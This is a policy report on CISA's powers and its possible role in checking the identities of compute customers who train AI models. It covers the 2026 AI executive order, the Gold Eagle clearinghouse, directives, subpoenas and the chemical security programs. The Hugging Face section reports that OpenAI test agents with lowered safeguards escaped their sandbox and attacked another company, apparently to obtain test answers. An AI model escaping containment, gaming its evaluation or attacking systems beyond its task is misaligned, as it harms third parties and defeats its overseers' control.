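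Then AI models became much better at hacking. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws, and gave it to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems first. CISA did not have access at that point, although some other agencies did, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA may have gained access later. CPO Magazine mentions reports that both CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code and networks.

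Whether companies call CISA matters more than whether it has access to one model. In May, two sources told Axios that CISA had played a secondary role in the government's response to such models and that the White House's cyber office had led the early calls with technology companies. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) also quotes an industry source who said that staff cuts and uncertainty had made it harder for companies to know who at CISA should receive their threat intelligence. These accounts are anonymous, but they are consistent with the agency's later absence from other AI projects. If companies no longer know whom to call, CISA has lost some of the contacts that make it a candidate for overseeing them.

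### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump gave CISA new AI tasks in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which concerns AI models that are good at hacking. The order classifies any model whose hacking ability passes a certain threshold as a "covered frontier model". CISA has a part in each of the main tasks but leads only one alone.

| Task | Who leads | CISA's part | Due |
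|---|---|---|---|
| Directives to secure federal civilian networks, and help for states, hospitals, banks and utilities in getting AI security tools | CISA, for DHS | Leads | July 2, 2026 |
| A clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Treasury consults it | July 2, 2026 |
| A benchmark that measures models' hacking ability, and the threshold for a covered model | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Shares the lead | August 1, 2026 |
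| The decision that a particular model is covered | Director of the NSA | The director consults it | No date |
| A voluntary arrangement for early government access to covered models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Shares the lead | August 1, 2026 |

The benchmark is classified, and developers may learn their results "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the government. A developer also cannot refuse the label, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. It can refuse only the next step, which is to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

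An earlier draft had set 90 days. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, Trump postponed signing it in May after industry complained of overregulation, and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Under a clause in the final order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a new AI model.

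That clause does not prohibit customer verification, because it concerns permission to build and release models rather than who rents the machines. It also limits only how agencies may interpret that section of the order, and Congress could still pass a licensing law. But the order does not help CISA with customer verification either. It does not mention compute providers or their customers, and all the work with private companies it assigns to CISA is voluntary. An administration that objected to 90 days of voluntary access would probably be reluctant to let CISA demand customer records.

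The order and the 2024 Commerce draft would also bring different developers to the government's attention. Under the draft, a provider would report a foreign customer when a training transaction took place, before anyone knew how capable the model would be. To benchmark a model, the government has to know that it exists and get access to it, which for a model still in development depends on the developer coming forward. The large American laboratories may well do so, but a foreign developer hiding behind a shell company will not.

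Even a known developer can keep a model hidden. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien), a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien warned that companies use their most capable models internally long before release, and never release some of them. He wanted the NSA to cover those models as well. Reports from compute providers could help with this, since a large training run uses the same chips whether or not the developer plans to sell the model.

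### The clearinghouse, the benchmark and the task force

The most visible result of the order is the clearinghouse, which the White House unveiled on July 14, 2026, under the name Gold Eagle. AI tools now find software flaws faster than companies can check and repair them, and several people may report the same flaw. Gold Eagle is supposed to collect the reports, confirm the flaws, remove duplicates and decide which flaws matter most. It then informs the software's makers through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for this purpose, as the law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). People who find flaws without AI are supposed to keep using VINCE directly.

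Treasury appears to lead Gold Eagle and CISA to supply much of its technology, though accounts of who runs the program differ. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury Department, with support from CISA and others, and CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* also describes Treasury as its manager. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that at the launch the administration had not specified who would oversee daily operations or how Gold Eagle would fit with CISA's existing programs. In August, CISA and Treasury launched the software that processes vulnerability reports, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026).

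There is little evidence yet of how well Gold Eagle works. The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" and announced that Gold Eagle was already taking in reports, but gave no figures. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts thought the promises overblown but saw some value in helping companies decide what to repair first. Gold Eagle can't order anyone to repair a flaw, and according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, its success also depends on companies trusting it enough to share what they find.

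CISA also issued a directive after the order, telling federal civilian agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws first.

The benchmark and the access arrangement are harder to judge. On August 3, a White House official said the arrangement had been complete by the deadline, but would not describe its contents or say when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies then agreed to the arrangement at a White House meeting that only a handful attended. The administration did not plan to publish the text, the threshold or the list of trusted partners.

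This secrecy may be justified, since publishing a test of hacking skill would help people train a model to score just below its threshold. But it also keeps outsiders from knowing how much of the work CISA did. The agency may have built a valuable team for judging AI models, or it may have attended meetings while the NSA did the testing. Cybersecurity Dive reported that many of CISA's AI security experts had left by the time Trump signed the order, though Andersen, by then acting director, insisted that the agency was ready to take a leading role. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, also questioned CISA's capacity.

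Commerce has closer ties to AI developers in one respect. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has testing agreements with them, and they frequently give it models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST (2026). Staff from other agencies may join the tests. CISA could therefore gain experience there too, but in tests run by Commerce, which wrote the customer verification draft.

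In October, Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", without CISA. Geller reported that it will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups, which overlaps heavily with what CISA does. A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could stumble in its work with infrastructure companies without CISA. They evidently still value the agency's contacts, but the White House has not made CISA its main link to the AI industry.

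### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real emergency tested these arrangements in July 2026. On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that an intruder had entered its systems. It suspected an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps without human direction. On July 21 OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing models' hacking skills with their safeguards lowered, and the models escaped the test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software. They then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

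Citing published investigations, the Texas Democrat Casar (2026) wrote in a letter to OpenAI that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the tests continued.

The break-in at Hugging Face was close to the center of CISA's mission, since another American technology company's AI agents had got in through a previously unknown flaw. It also came to light two days after the White House unveiled a clearinghouse for flaws discovered by AI. But the public record does not show CISA taking part in the response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reported the break-in to law enforcement agencies but does not name them. Rozen reported for Reuters that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing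 and was monitoring events.

Congress had to ask OpenAI directly. On July 31 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). The letter did not mention CISA, which their subcommittee oversees. Rep. Casar and 28 other House members sent a longer letter (Rep. Casar's office, 2026) asking whether OpenAI had told CISA about the previously unknown flaws its models had found, and whether it had shared information about the incident with any government agency. OpenAI replied on August 31, and two days later Casar complained that the reply named no agency.

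CISA may have helped quietly, as it often does with companies that want confidentiality. An unconfirmed report from the news site Forkast links the incident to two flaws that CISA added on August 27 to its public list of flaws attackers are using. If the report is right, CISA did some of its usual work of warning others, six weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. There is no sign that CISA led the response or that either company turned to it first. Neither company had to report the incident to CISA, because the rule requiring such reports was not yet in force.

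Identity checks would not have helped stop this attack, because any company that rents chips to OpenAI already knows who it is. Such checks are most useful when the customer is unknown. In this case, the government did not know soon enough what OpenAI's agents were doing on the machines.

### Knowing the systems and knowing the customers

At cloud companies, CISA deals mostly with security engineers, who know which accounts show unusual activity, how intruders got in, and which software needs fixing. Sales, finance and legal staff are usually the ones who know who owns a customer, what its contract says and where its payments come from. An overseer would need regular contact with those staff, but little of CISA's present work with cloud companies requires it.

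The teams that investigate abuse have both kinds of knowledge. When they get an attacking server's address, they look at the false name and payment card on the account, and at other accounts that share them. CISA's contacts with these teams would be a real advantage against hackers, but not against a customer who has attacked nobody.

In the same collection of comments on the June order, Rosen and O'Brien include a proposal from their colleague Matthew Mittelsteadt that would widen the area of overlap. He suggested expanding the clearinghouse into an exchange for tracking malicious AI agents, where AI developers and cloud providers would combine signals from their networks to detect and disrupt them. He also wanted AI agents that deal with critical systems to carry identities, so that defenders could monitor them. Investigators could use the exchange to trace a harmful agent to the account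 that runs it, but because the identity would belong to the agent, someone would still have to find out who owned the company behind the account.

The information that Commerce wanted in 2024 gives a more exact picture of where CISA could help.

| Information about the customer | What a reviewer needs to know | What CISA's cloud and AI work offers |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and beneficial owners | Company registries, shell companies, sanctions | Almost nothing |
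| Means and source of payment | Banking and financial crime | Almost nothing |
| Internet addresses used to reach the account | Which addresses hackers have used | A strong basis for comparison |
| Size and dates of the training run, and type of chip | How developers train AI models | Some help, though much of its AI work concerns security |
| Protection of model weights, and past breaches | Network and cloud security | Its strongest subject |

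CISA could therefore tell whether a customer guards its model well and whether its internet addresses have appeared in earlier attacks. It would need other sources for the rest. Treasury is better placed to gather much of it, since it has FinCEN and an office that enforces sanctions. Since July 2026 Treasury has also led the clearinghouse through which AI companies report software flaws, so it is now building the kind of security contacts that used to set CISA apart.

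## The orders and subpoenas CISA can already issue

CISA has two kinds of compulsory power that it can use today. It can order federal civilian agencies to secure their systems, and it can issue a subpoena that makes a service provider name the customer behind a vulnerable machine. The subpoena is the closest thing CISA has to customer verification, but Congress allowed it for one narrow purpose. (A separate subpoena, in the U.S. Code's *Noncompliance with required reporting* section, is for companies that fail to report serious cyber incidents.)

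### Directives to federal agencies

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 lets DHS issue binding operational directives, and CISA does so on the department's behalf. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section defines one as "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information and systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat. CISA therefore can't address one to a company. Defense and intelligence systems are exempt.

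Even CISA's directives to civilian agencies must follow the policies of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. OMB can revise or repeal a directive that departs from those policies.

CISA tracks compliance through the agencies' own reports and through monitoring software on their networks. By law, DHS may also search civilian agencies' systems for flaws and intruders without asking them first. It has no such right at private companies, where CISA's teams work only on request.

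The monitoring still has gaps. GAO found that CISA had not finished its work on tracking the agencies' cloud systems. In October 2026 a coalition of security firms and infrastructure operators pointed out that CISA also lacks a full picture of the computers that run heating, power and other machinery in federal buildings (Starks, 2026, *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*).

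An agency that ignores a directive breaks the law, but CISA cannot punish it. Jeanette Manfra, then a senior DHS cybersecurity official, said in 2018 that the department had no authority to impose fines and was "not going to kick some federal agency off the Internet" (FCW, *DHS grapples with cyber enforcement*, 2019). DHS can call the agency's leaders to a meeting, offer technical help, and tell the White House which agencies are behind. OMB has more leverage because it can restrict an agency's technology budget.

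### The audit of Directive 25-01

CISA issued the directive with the most bearing on cloud companies, *BOD 25-01*, in December 2024. It made many of CISA's secure settings for cloud software compulsory. CISA had drawn up the settings after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian hackers entered federal networks through a tampered software update, and had tested them with 13 agencies, CyberScoop reported. *BOD 25-01* initially covered only Microsoft 365, a package of email and office software.

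Agencies had three deadlines in 2025:

- By February 21, they had to list every "tenant" (an organization's own section of a cloud service) and the office that owned it.
- By April 25, they had to install CISA's tools for checking the settings and start reporting the results, either automatically or every quarter.
- By June 20, they had to turn on all the compulsory settings.

The first of these tasks amounted to a small register of cloud customers, but the customers had to identify themselves, and all of them were parts of the federal government. The directive imposed no duties on Microsoft.

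On September 23, 2026, the DHS inspector general published OIG-26-30, an audit of the results. The auditors checked 102 agencies against the full list of required settings (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). They found that 88, or 86%, had not put all the settings in place by the June 2025 deadline. In February 2026, 78 were still noncompliant.

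The inspector general concluded that compliance "had not improved". That is slightly harsh, since the number of noncompliant agencies had fallen by ten in eight months. But at that rate, it would take about five years for all of them to comply.

The missing settings included basic ones. Some agencies had not blocked outdated login methods, which often do not support a second proof of identity. Others had not enforced multi-factor authentication or set up a policy to protect sensitive and personal information. CISA had asked private companies to promote multi-factor authentication in its Secure by Design pledge, but it could not get every agency to turn it on, even by order.

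The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. According to the audit, CISA did not respond to the report.

### How much partial compliance is worth

The auditors counted an agency as noncompliant if it had missed a single setting, so an agency with nearly all of them in place counted the same as one with none. Some gaps may also have been deliberate, because the directive lets an agency's officials accept the risk of leaving a setting off if their work requires it, as long as they explain this to CISA.

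Earlier directives improved security even though agencies did not fully comply. GAO's *Information Technology* (2020) found that directives had often been effective, but that agencies missed deadlines and DHS did not consistently make sure they finished the work. Under a 2015 directive, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 critical flaws within 30 days, according to GAO figures reported by ExecutiveGov. Another directive gave agencies 45 days to update certain devices, but Smart Cities Dive reported that only half had done so within six months and that the whole job took two years.

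So Directive 25-01 has probably made federal email safer. How much safer depends on which settings are missing. An agency that skipped multi-factor authentication may have left open the easiest way in, however many other settings it turned on. The audit's totals do not show which settings are missing or how many break-ins the directive prevented.

More power also might not have solved the problem. The delays that GAO studied had partly technical causes, such as old devices that agencies had to replace. Agencies do not always obey even OMB, despite its influence over their budgets. In September 2026 GAO found that most civilian agencies had not carried out OMB's 2023 requirements for internet-connected devices and building machinery.

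For the same reason, the audit is a poor predictor of how compute providers would respond to CISA. Congress could let CISA fine companies, and a fine would hurt a company more than a critical report hurts an agency. The audit is better evidence of CISA's experience as an enforcer. CISA's compulsory orders have gone to other government agencies, and when they fell behind, CISA could remind or report them but not penalize them.

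Partial compliance would also be less useful in customer verification than in securing agencies' settings. An agency that fixes its settings protects its own data even if other agencies don't fix theirs, but a customer who wants to hide needs only one lax provider.

### Orders to Microsoft's customers

An emergency in 2024 showed how little CISA can require of a cloud company. That January, Microsoft disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that works for the Russian state, had broken into its corporate email. This breach was separate from the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion. The stolen messages included correspondence with federal agencies, and some contained passwords or other login details. The hackers were using such details to try to enter Microsoft customers' systems.

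CISA responded in April with an emergency directive, *ED 24-02*. The law lets CISA issue such a directive when a threat to an agency's information is substantial, and order the agency to take "any lawful action" with its systems. Agencies that learned of exposed passwords had to change them at once and search their login records for intruders by April 30. All affected agencies had to send CISA a first progress report by April 8, then find out what the stolen messages contained and assess the damage by April 30.

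To do this work, the agencies needed information from Microsoft about which messages the hackers had taken. CISA did not order Microsoft to provide it. CISA wrote in the directive that Microsoft "has agreed to provide metadata" (details such as who sent a message and when) to a federal task force that asked for it. Microsoft had also told CISA it would send metadata directly to agencies whose stolen emails contained passwords.

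The emergency power covers systems that a contractor runs for an agency, but CISA still has to address its order to the head of the agency. Microsoft ran its corporate email for its own use, so CISA could not order it to secure those accounts or explain how the hackers got in. CISA also could not order Microsoft's private customers to do anything. When CISA (2024) publicly announced the directive, it said that other organizations might have been affected but that the requirements applied only to federal civilian agencies.

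CISA's strongest threat against a supplier is to order agencies to stop using its product. DHS did this to Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, in 2017. The threat works only on companies that sell to the government.

### Reaching companies through contracts

CISA can also influence suppliers through government contracts. Directive 26-04, issued in June 2026 on repairing the most dangerous flaws first, does not apply to contractors, but agencies have to review their contracts with companies that support or run their systems, as the law firm Wiley noted in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

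Cloud companies may therefore find the same requirements in their contracts, or in FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Companies that do not sell to the government may follow a directive voluntarily. Michael Garcia, a former CISA employee who now works for the coalition that wants a directive on building machinery, told Starks that such a directive would send "a very strong signal to the private sector".

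In theory, the government could use the same method to make cloud providers identify their customers, by refusing to buy from any that don't. But a directive has to serve the security of federal information. CISA might argue that an unknown customer sharing an agency's hardware endangers the agency's data. Checks on a customer who rents a separate cluster of chips and has no contact with federal systems would be much harder to justify.

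### A subpoena for the name behind a machine

CISA's other power does apply to private companies. Suppose a CISA analyst searching the internet finds a controller of the kind that runs pumps at water utilities, with a known flaw that would let a stranger take it over. The analyst can see the controller's internet address and which provider the address belongs to, but not which utility owns the controller.

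The provider knows who the owner is because it bills the utility. However, CISA's *CY2022 Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Year in Review* (2023) explains that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally prohibits internet and cloud companies from giving the government information about their customers without legal process. CISA therefore could not warn the owner about a danger it could see.

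Congress solved this problem in section 1716 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021. The section lets CISA issue administrative subpoenas, which are demands for records that an agency can make without first going to a judge. The rules are now in the U.S. Code section titled *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*.

CISA may use the subpoena only if a system connected to the internet has a specific security flaw, CISA has reason to believe the flaw relates to critical infrastructure, and CISA cannot identify the system's owner or operator. It may not use the subpoena for home computers, phones or other personal devices. Each subpoena can cover no more than 20 devices or systems.

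CISA can ask for four types of information, which it lists in CISA's *Subpoena Process*:

- the customer's name
- the customer's address
- how long the customer has had the service, and which types of service it uses
- its telephone or subscriber number, including any temporary internet address.

Congress did not give CISA the power to subpoena records of when a customer was connected, or of the customer's means and source of payment. The privacy law lets investigators subpoena both in other cases.

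Before CISA sends a subpoena, the analyst must assess the risk and document every reasonable attempt to find the owner another way. CISA's lawyers and privacy staff then review the request. CISA must also coordinate with the Justice Department, including the FBI, so that a warning does not interfere with a criminal investigation. Under the internal rules in CISA's *Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Function* (2023), staff follow up if the FBI has not answered within 72 hours. An authorized official then adds a digital signature, without which the subpoena is invalid.

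If the provider refuses to answer, CISA can ask the Attorney General to take it to court, and the Justice Department decides whether to do so. CISA cannot fine the provider.

Within seven days of getting the name, CISA must tell the owner about the flaw and the subpoena. It must also explain that the owner need not reply. Congress specified that CISA's procedures may not require the owner to take any action, and that section 1716 gives the government no new authority to regulate the cybersecurity of private infrastructure.

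CISA must delete personal information within six months unless the person agrees to let it keep the information longer. If the system turns out to be unrelated to critical infrastructure, CISA must destroy the nonpublic information as soon as it has notified the owner. It may give the owner's identity to another agency only after a cyber incident that involves the same flaw, and usually only with the owner's consent.

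These limits were partly a response to concerns from civil liberties groups. While Congress was considering the bill, SC Media reported that some groups worried about abuse or "mission creep" at an agency that had no law enforcement background and had never issued subpoenas.

### What the subpoenas have achieved

CISA issued its first two subpoenas in spring 2021, according to CyberScoop, and 47 by the end of that year. In 2022 it issued 122, covering 544 devices. Providers' answers led it to the owners of 374. Another 118 were decoys set up to attract hackers, or belonged to organizations outside critical infrastructure. CISA had not received answers about the remaining 52 by the end of the year.

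In 2022, CISA warned 177 organizations about 423 devices, including cases left over from 2021. Of those organizations, 109 never replied. CISA later scanned the internet and could no longer see 116 of the devices (27%), which suggests that the owners had fixed them or taken them offline. CISA acknowledged that some may have disappeared for other reasons.

The number of devices that CISA credited the subpoenas with helping to fix then rose to more than 690 in 2023, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA’s 2023 Year in Review highlights efforts to safeguard critical infrastructure*, and to more than 1,200 in 2024, according to a summary republished by IFCPP, a foundation for the protection of cultural property. CISA had given the job of contacting owners to its regional offices in September 2022, and it reported that owners responded better afterward. CISA may have changed how it counted, though.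 The 2022 report counts devices that vanished from scans, while the later summaries give only a round number of devices whose repair CISA says it "drove".

The program has also given CISA some practice in protecting customer data. CISA's *Privacy Review of Administrative Subpoenas* (2022) examined all 70 requests that analysts had started in 2021. The reviewers found that staff had followed the procedures and deleted personal information on time. Incomplete records made it hard at first to confirm that people had agreed to let CISA keep their details, so the reviewers recommended better documentation. The reviewers came from CISA's own privacy office but had not helped write the procedures.

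This is a good record for a small program, but the information was mostly names and contact details, which are much less sensitive than records of AI training runs.

### Why the subpoena does not reach AI customers

Suppose a foreign developer uses a shell company to rent 10,000 chips from an American compute provider. Renting chips is not a security flaw, so CISA has no grounds for a subpoena, no matter how large the training run is or what the finished model could do.

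If the developer left a flaw in its rented servers, CISA might have an argument for issuing a subpoena, because the law covers commercial and scientific systems that relate to critical infrastructure, and critical infrastructure includes information technology. But the subpoena would be a way to warn the developer and of little use for investigating it.

| | The subpoena | The 2024 Commerce draft |
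|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A security flaw in a system whose owner CISA cannot identify | A foreign customer's account, or a large training run |
| Identity | Name, address and subscriber number | These details and the beneficial owners |
| Payment | Not available | Means and source of payment |
| Training run | Not available | Size, dates and type of chip |
| Retention | Six months for personal information, unless the person agrees to longer | At least two years after the account closes or was last used |

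CISA would probably get the name of the shell company. Within seven days it would have to tell that company about the subpoena, which would alert the developer to the government's inquiry. CISA also could not pass the name to Commerce to enforce export controls, because Congress allows other agencies to receive the information only for cybersecurity purposes or to enforce the subpoena.

The subpoena also does not require the provider to check what its customer told it. This matters more for a developer hiding behind a shell company than for a water utility, which usually has no reason to give its internet provider a false name.

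CISA could not get around these limits by asking compute providers to volunteer their customer lists. The privacy law that made the subpoena necessary generally prevents cloud companies from sharing them on request, unless their customers have consented. A reporting scheme would need a legal basis for disclosure to the government as well as for the identity checks.

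## Two CISA programs built on identity checks: chemical plants and ammonium nitrate

CISA once had much more power over private companies than it has today. Starting in 2007, its predecessor and then CISA itself regulated security at chemical plants under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). They could inspect a plant, order its owner to fix weaknesses, and fine an owner who refused. From 2015 they also checked the names of people with access to these plants against the government's terrorist watchlist. Congress let the program lapse in July 2023.

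CISA has a second program, not yet in operation, that would identify everyone who buys or sells ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that terrorists have used in bombs. This is the closest CISA has come to customer verification, but the agency still has no final rule nearly 19 years after Congress ordered the program.

### How CISA regulated chemical plants

DHS listed more than 300 dangerous chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. A plant that reached any of these thresholds had to describe its stocks in an online questionnaire. The agency then estimated how much harm a release or theft could cause and sorted the high-risk plants into four tiers.

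According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 audit, about 45,000 American plants produced, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023. CISA had designated about 3,200 of them, or 7%, as high-risk. An overseer of compute customers could similarly collect a short form from many customers and look closely at a few.

Each high-risk plant had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, on subjects such as fences, access control, cybersecurity and background checks. CISA approved the plan, and its inspectors were supposed to visit every two years to check that the plant was following it. If it wasn't, CISA could order the owner to correct the problem. Owners who ignored an order risked fines of up to $25,000 a day, later adjusted for inflation, and CISA could close the plant.

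The standard on shipping came close to customer verification. In its guidance, DHS suggested that plants selling dangerous chemicals run a "know your customer" program. A plant could confirm that a delivery address belonged to a real business, look into the customer's finances, refuse cash, and ask what the chemical was for. But Congress had barred DHS from rejecting a plan because it lacked any particular measure, so a plant could propose other measures instead. CISA reviewed the plants' procedures but left the plants to judge their own customers.

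### Backlogs and inspections

The program started slowly. In April 2013, six years after DHS issued the rule, GAO estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review the plans that plants had already submitted. DHS then sped up its reviews, and by 2015 GAO expected it to clear the backlog in 9 to 12 months.

DHS was slower to start inspecting whether plants carried out their plans. By April 2015, it had done these inspections at only 83 of the 1,727 plants with approved plans. Nearly half of the 83 were not doing everything they had promised. DHS had not fined any of them, because its officials thought they would get better results by working with the owners.

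By the end of the program, CISA was inspecting about 160 plants a month, by its own account, and more than a third of inspections found at least one gap in security. At that pace it could visit all 3,200 plants in 20 months, within its two-year target. CISA and its predecessor took most of a decade to learn to run such a large inspection program.

The inspections' effect on plant safety is hard to determine. GAO wanted to examine CISA's figures on inspections and violations, but CISA no longer kept them in a form the auditors could readily review. CISA also had not assessed the effects of ending the program. An overseer of compute customers would need to keep better records, because it might have to link a new customer to one that a provider had reported years earlier.

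### Checking names against the watchlist

High-risk plants had to run background checks on everyone with unescorted access to restricted areas, including visitors. A company could verify a worker's identity, criminal record and right to work. It could not look for ties to terrorism, because the government does not share its watchlist with companies. CISA's predecessor therefore started the Personnel Surety Program in 2015, which gave plants four options:

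- send workers' names, dates of birth and similar details to the agency, which compared them with the watchlist
- rely on a check that another DHS program had already made
- electronically verify a worker's TSA transportation credential, which uses fingerprints
- look at a badge from any federal program that regularly checks its members for terrorist ties.

When the program ended, CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people. Over its lifetime, the program found 13 people who were on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. CISA spent about $500,000 a year on it for around eight years, or about $8 per person, excluding the companies' own costs. The 13 matches do not show how many attacks the program prevented, if any. The program may also have discouraged people from applying for jobs at these plants, which would not appear in the count.

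The low cost is encouraging for customer verification because it suggests that CISA can check many names against a list for little money. But the list already existed, and the employers had met the workers and seen their documents. A company created last month to hide a foreign AI developer would pass a name check, since nobody would have had time to list it. To catch it, somebody would have to find out who owned it, which CISA did not do under CFATS.

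The chemical industry's coordinating council, three trade associations and six companies all told GAO that losing the service was the most significant challenge since CFATS ended. CISA had given companies information they could not get elsewhere. Compute providers might also value a government office that checked a large customer and its owners against intelligence that providers cannot see.

The companies also told GAO that their longtime contacts at CISA had let them discuss weaknesses candidly, without fear of sanctions. This is some evidence that companies will still talk openly to an agency that can punish them. But GAO chose the companies partly on CISA's recommendation, and interviewed them after CISA had lost its power over chemical plants. Their trust may also have depended on how rarely CISA fined companies.

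### The end of CFATS

Congress never made CFATS permanent, so it had to keep renewing the program. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. Supporters in the Senate tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. He wanted Congress to first examine whether the program worked and whether it duplicated other rules. Paul has since also held up the 2015 information-sharing law.

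The authority expired on July 28, 2023, and CISA can no longer make plants report their chemicals, inspect them, enforce their security plans or check their workers' names. Plant owners now decide for themselves how much security they need. CISA also lost the information it had used to find high-risk plants, so it does not know which plants have become dangerous since.

A planned update of the rule ended with the program. DHS first asked for comments on changes in August 2014, and CISA sent a draft to the White House for review in April 2023. The draft was to cover cybersecurity and the list of chemicals, among other things. CISA withdrew it in January 2025 without publishing it. Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Announces Withdrawal of CFATS NPRM* (2025), a post on a specialist blog, noted that the outgoing Biden administration was withdrawing many drafts that week, probably because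 it expected Trump's officials to block them. The post concluded that CFATS was dead in any case.

CISA and some members of Congress were still pressing to renew CFATS in 2024, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). The new administration's budget request for fiscal 2026 instead proposed cutting 224 positions and $40 million from the work that remained from CFATS. It would also have ended ChemLock, a voluntary program that gives plants free security advice, assessments and training. ChemLock has survived, but CISA has stopped most of its on-site assessments. CISA had 214 active employees working on chemical security in September 2024 and 52 a year later.

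In September 2026, GAO made the most recent attempt to bring back part of CFATS, recommending that CISA find a way for plants to have their workers checked voluntarily. DHS rejected the recommendation. CISA officials had told GAO that far more than 3,200 plants might want to take part, and that CISA would have to protect Social Security numbers and other personal data. They also said CISA had no explicit authority to restart the old program, and they had not formally assessed whether its role as the chemical sector's lead agency would allow a voluntary one.

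Congress had not restored CFATS by then. *Reader Comment* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026), by the same blogger, says a revival would be difficult both in Congress and as a regulation, and expresses hope for a law to strengthen ChemLock instead. A law on compute customers could avoid lapsing as CFATS did if it had no expiry date, although Congress often prefers one for a new program.

### The proposed steps for buying ammonium nitrate

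Ammonium nitrate is used mainly as a fertilizer and in explosives for mining and construction. In 1995 it was the main ingredient of the bomb that killed 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City. The fertilizer industry and the federal explosives bureau, ATF, responded with a voluntary know-your-customer program, and many states made buyers register.

In December 2007 Congress ordered DHS to regulate ammonium nitrate sales across the country. It set no expiry date for the law, and in 2018 it assigned the work to CISA. The law is now in the U.S. Code under the title *Regulation of the sale and transfer of ammonium nitrate*.

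DHS's draft rule, *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011), sets out the details. Under the rule, a farmer would buy a ton of the fertilizer from a local dealer as follows.

1. Registration. The farmer and the dealer's sales staff each apply on a DHS website. They give their name, address, telephone number, date and place of birth, citizenship, gender, and the number of a passport, driver's license or similar document. The law also requires buyers to state what they intend to use the chemical for.

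2. Screening. DHS compares each applicant with the terrorist watchlist. It normally has 72 hours to approve or refuse the application, and an applicant can appeal a refusal.

3. A number. Approved applicants get a registration number that lasts five years. DHS keeps checking them against the watchlist during that time and can withdraw the number.

4. The check at the sale. Before handing over the fertilizer, the dealer enters the farmer's name and number on another website, or phones a call center. DHS confirms that the number is valid, about as quickly as a shop gets approval for a credit card. The dealer also looks at the farmer's photo identification.

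5. Records. The dealer records the date, quantity, payment, delivery address and identity of the buyer, and keeps the record for at least two years. DHS can inspect these records, usually with 24 hours' notice.

A dealer who broke the rules would face a fine of up to $50,000 per violation. Dealers would have to report thefts and unexplained losses to ATF within a day.

The law also includes two protections that compute providers would probably want before they reported their customers. It generally forbids DHS to disclose what it learns from the program, except to officials and contractors who need the information and, in some cases, to law enforcement and state agencies. And if a dealer reasonably suspects that a buyer is planning a crime with explosives, the buyer cannot successfully sue the dealer for refusing the sale or for reporting it in good faith.

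DHS expected the rule to cover between about 65,000 and 106,000 farms and other businesses. Its central estimate of the cost was $671 million over ten years, three-quarters of it from the checks at the point of sale. The federal government would pay about $55 million. DHS calculated that the rule would be worth its cost if it prevented one attack the size of the Oklahoma City bombing every 14 years.

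### Why there is still no rule

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | Congress orders the program and gives DHS 90 days to decide which mixtures it covers |
| October 2008 | DHS asks for comments before drafting a rule |
| August 2011 | DHS publishes the draft |
| July 2012 | DHS commissions explosives tests from Sandia National Laboratories |
| June 2019 | CISA publishes a censored version of the results and asks for comments |
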